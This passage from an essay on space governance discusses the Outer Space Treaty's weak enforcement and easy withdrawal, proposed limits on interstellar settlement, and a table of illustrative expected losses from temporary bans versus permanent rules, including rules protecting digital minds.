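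The Outer Space Treaty has weak enforcement provisions, with no court, inspectorate or penalties. A state that expects another's activities to interfere harmfully with its own can ask for consultations, and parties may visit one another's Moon stations on a reciprocal basis. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it and its crew. A national law against slavery could therefore apply aboard a starship, but only while the registering state was willing and able to enforce it.

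A party can also leave the treaty easily, by giving one year's notice under Article XVI. A country could launch a probe towards a star five light-years away, give notice the next day, and be free of the treaty about four years before the probe arrived. Saudi Arabia used a similar procedure to leave the 1979 Moon Agreement, a separate treaty with far fewer parties.

Forethought suggests adding a clause to future space laws that would allow travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement, or only for verified scientific purposes. Other restrictions could take effect automatically once an intelligence explosion began, or once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Governments might accept such terms now because they think rapid expansion is extremely unlikely within the next few decades. But a government that agreed for that reason might withdraw as soon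 as the clause began to restrict it, so the clause would need much stronger rules on withdrawal than the present treaty has.

### A temporary ban or a permanent rule

If a temporary ban on interstellar settlement proves unnecessary, the direct loss is tiny. The expansion of the universe is shrinking the region that ships from Earth could ever reach. That region's radius is about 16 billion light-years and falls by roughly one light-year a year, so each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of its volume out of reach. By this measure, a permanent rule that made the future 1 per cent worse would do as much damage as delaying all settlement for about 50 million years.

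That comparison makes the ban look better than it is, because it leaves out the chance that civilisation might die out while it waited. If staying in one solar system for a century adds even 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction, that added risk matters far more than the lost galaxies. The ban might also never end. The table shows the loss from several mistakes, as a share of the value that settlers from Earth could otherwise have created. The probabilities are illustrative.

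| Mistake | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| An unnecessary 100-year ban ends on time | 0.000002% |
| The same ban adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction | 0.1% |
| The same ban has a 1% chance of never ending | 1% |
| A permanent rule makes every settlement 5% worse | 5% |
| An unnecessary ban on leaving lasts forever | Nearly everything |

Even the last of these might not leave space empty. Forethought estimates a chance of around 50 per cent that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if no civilisation from Earth did. In that case, a permanent ban might mainly determine who lives there, and the loss would depend on how good the aliens' civilisation was.

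A ban can also expire too early, before people have agreed how to protect captive minds. Settlers may then leave without any rule, and the suffering they cause could far outweigh the value of a prompt start. A permanent rule against torturing minds like ours would prevent some of that suffering even if it left out other kinds of mind, provided later generations could extend it. If the rule wrongly prohibited harmless programs, every settlement would lose the good those programs could have done, for as long as the rule lasted.
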